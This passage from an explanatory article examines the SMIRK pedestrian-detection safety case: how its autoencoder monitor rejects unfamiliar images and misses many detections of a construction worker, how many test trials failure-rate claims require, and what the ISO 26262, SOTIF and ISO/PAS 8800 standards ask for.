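SMIRK also passed 13 scenarios with cones, cubes and other simple shapes, for which it should not brake. It passed again when the researchers randomly changed the numbers in all 38 scenarios by up to 10%.

### The monitor that rejects unfamiliar images

SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It compresses the part of the image around the detected pedestrian into 1,024 numbers. Because it learned from the training images, it should rebuild familiar pedestrians well and unfamiliar objects badly. SMIRK rejects the detection if the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels exceeds 0.004. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is a typical error of √0.004 ≈ 0.063, or 16 brightness levels out of 255.

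On the final test set, the monitor rejected all the simple shapes. Within 80 metres, it cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The next table shows misses at all distances for each of the three people, counted in images.

| Simulated person | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
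| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Most of the detector's own misses were of the child, and nearly all of them occurred at more than 80 metres. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 misses that the monitor added. The training images included no construction workers, so the monitor may have reacted to his clothes.

All 2,762 added misses fall within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent. The three people appear in the same scenarios, so about a third of the 87,012 pedestrian images at that distance, or 29,000, should show the worker. The system therefore misses him in about 9% of these images (2,546/29,000). The 7% limit applies to everyone together, so the system meets it with an average of 3.2% even though the rate for the worker is higher than 7%. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately only for the child, whom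 they considered the hardest case.

A single rejection can also affect a whole encounter, because once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK permanently treats it as unfamiliar. If the rejections fell on 9% of images independently, the monitor would reject the worker at least once in 85% of encounters that last 20 images, or two seconds (1 − 0.91^20). If they all came from a few encounters, the figure would be about 9%. Four of the 25 scenarios included the worker, and SMIRK braked for him in all four, so 85% is probably too high, but four scenarios are too few to be sure.

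A more basic limitation is that the final monitor runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian. It therefore reduces false alarms but offers no protection when the detector misses someone, for example in the dark. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image, which showed promise for noticing nightfall and heavy fog but could not pick out the simple shapes. They then switched to the area around the detection.

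A monitor for missed objects has to check the conditions directly. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring the ambient light on the drone and telling the operator when it is too dark for the detector. This works even when the detector returns no boxes, but somebody must already know that darkness is a problem. Measuring light would not have alerted the Air Force to a new viewing angle.

### How many trials each condition needs

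The SMIRK safety case states its conditions, gives evidence for them and relies on a monitor for unfamiliar objects. The evidence in each condition has to be large enough to support the claim. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the tester needs

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1.

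That means 299 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs 473 trials in total to support the same claim. For a limit of 10%, 29 trials without a failure are enough.

SMIRK's 25 scenarios without a failure to brake would support an upper limit of about 11% on the failure rate. Even that claim is too strong, because the researchers chose the scenarios to cover pairs of values rather than drawing them at random from the situations a car would meet. Supporting a separate limit of 1% for each of the 2,430 combinations would take 2,430 × 299 = 726,570 trials. Simulating one scenario a minute would take 505 days, and no test track could run that many trials.

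Making many claims also requires more evidence for each one. If the tester wants to be 95% confident that the limits for 100 conditions are all correct, Bonferroni's correction lowers the allowed chance of error for each condition from 0.05 to 0.0005, which raises the number of trials needed per condition from 299 to 757.

SMIRK's test set has 208,884 images, but they are far from independent. The simulator took ten images a second, so neighbouring ones are almost identical. The images also show only three different people, so the sample size for a claim about how people look is three. Even if the system had never missed any of the three, the result would only rule out, with about 95% confidence, that it fails for more than 63% of such people, since (1 − 0.63)³ is about 0.05. If the test set had included a second businessman instead of the construction worker, it might not have revealed the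 monitor's weakness.

Random trials can include conditions that nobody listed, but a condition that occurs in one trial in 1,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in 299 random trials. A list of conditions and a random sample of this size are therefore both likely to miss a rare problem that nobody has thought of.

The calculation gives the number of trials needed for a chosen limit, but someone still has to decide whether 1% is low enough. A National Academies report on AI testing in the US Air Force concludes that the people who will use a system have as much say as its developers and testers in how much testing is enough. A rescue team may accept a detector that misses one person in ten if it searches ground that nobody would otherwise cover, but missing one pedestrian in ten is harder to defend in a braking system, even with a driver at the wheel.

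### What road-vehicle standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. But a detector can miss a pedestrian in fog even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers this kind of hazard. It was still a draft when Borg and colleagues built their safety case, and ISO published it in 2022.

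Under SOTIF, developers must identify the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and test the system in them. They must then look for dangerous scenarios they had not thought of and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. If the remaining risk is too high, they have to change the system or restrict its use, for example by switching it off in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including how to set requirements for the training data and build a safety argument.

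Neither document sets a minimum recall or a number of pedestrians to test in each condition. Borg and colleagues note that under SOTIF, each company decides how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. The search for unknown scenarios was the least developed part of the work on SMIRK. Changing the numbers in a listed scenario by up to 10% can move a pedestrian a few metres or make the car slightly faster, but it cannot add rain, a cyclist or a second pedestrian.
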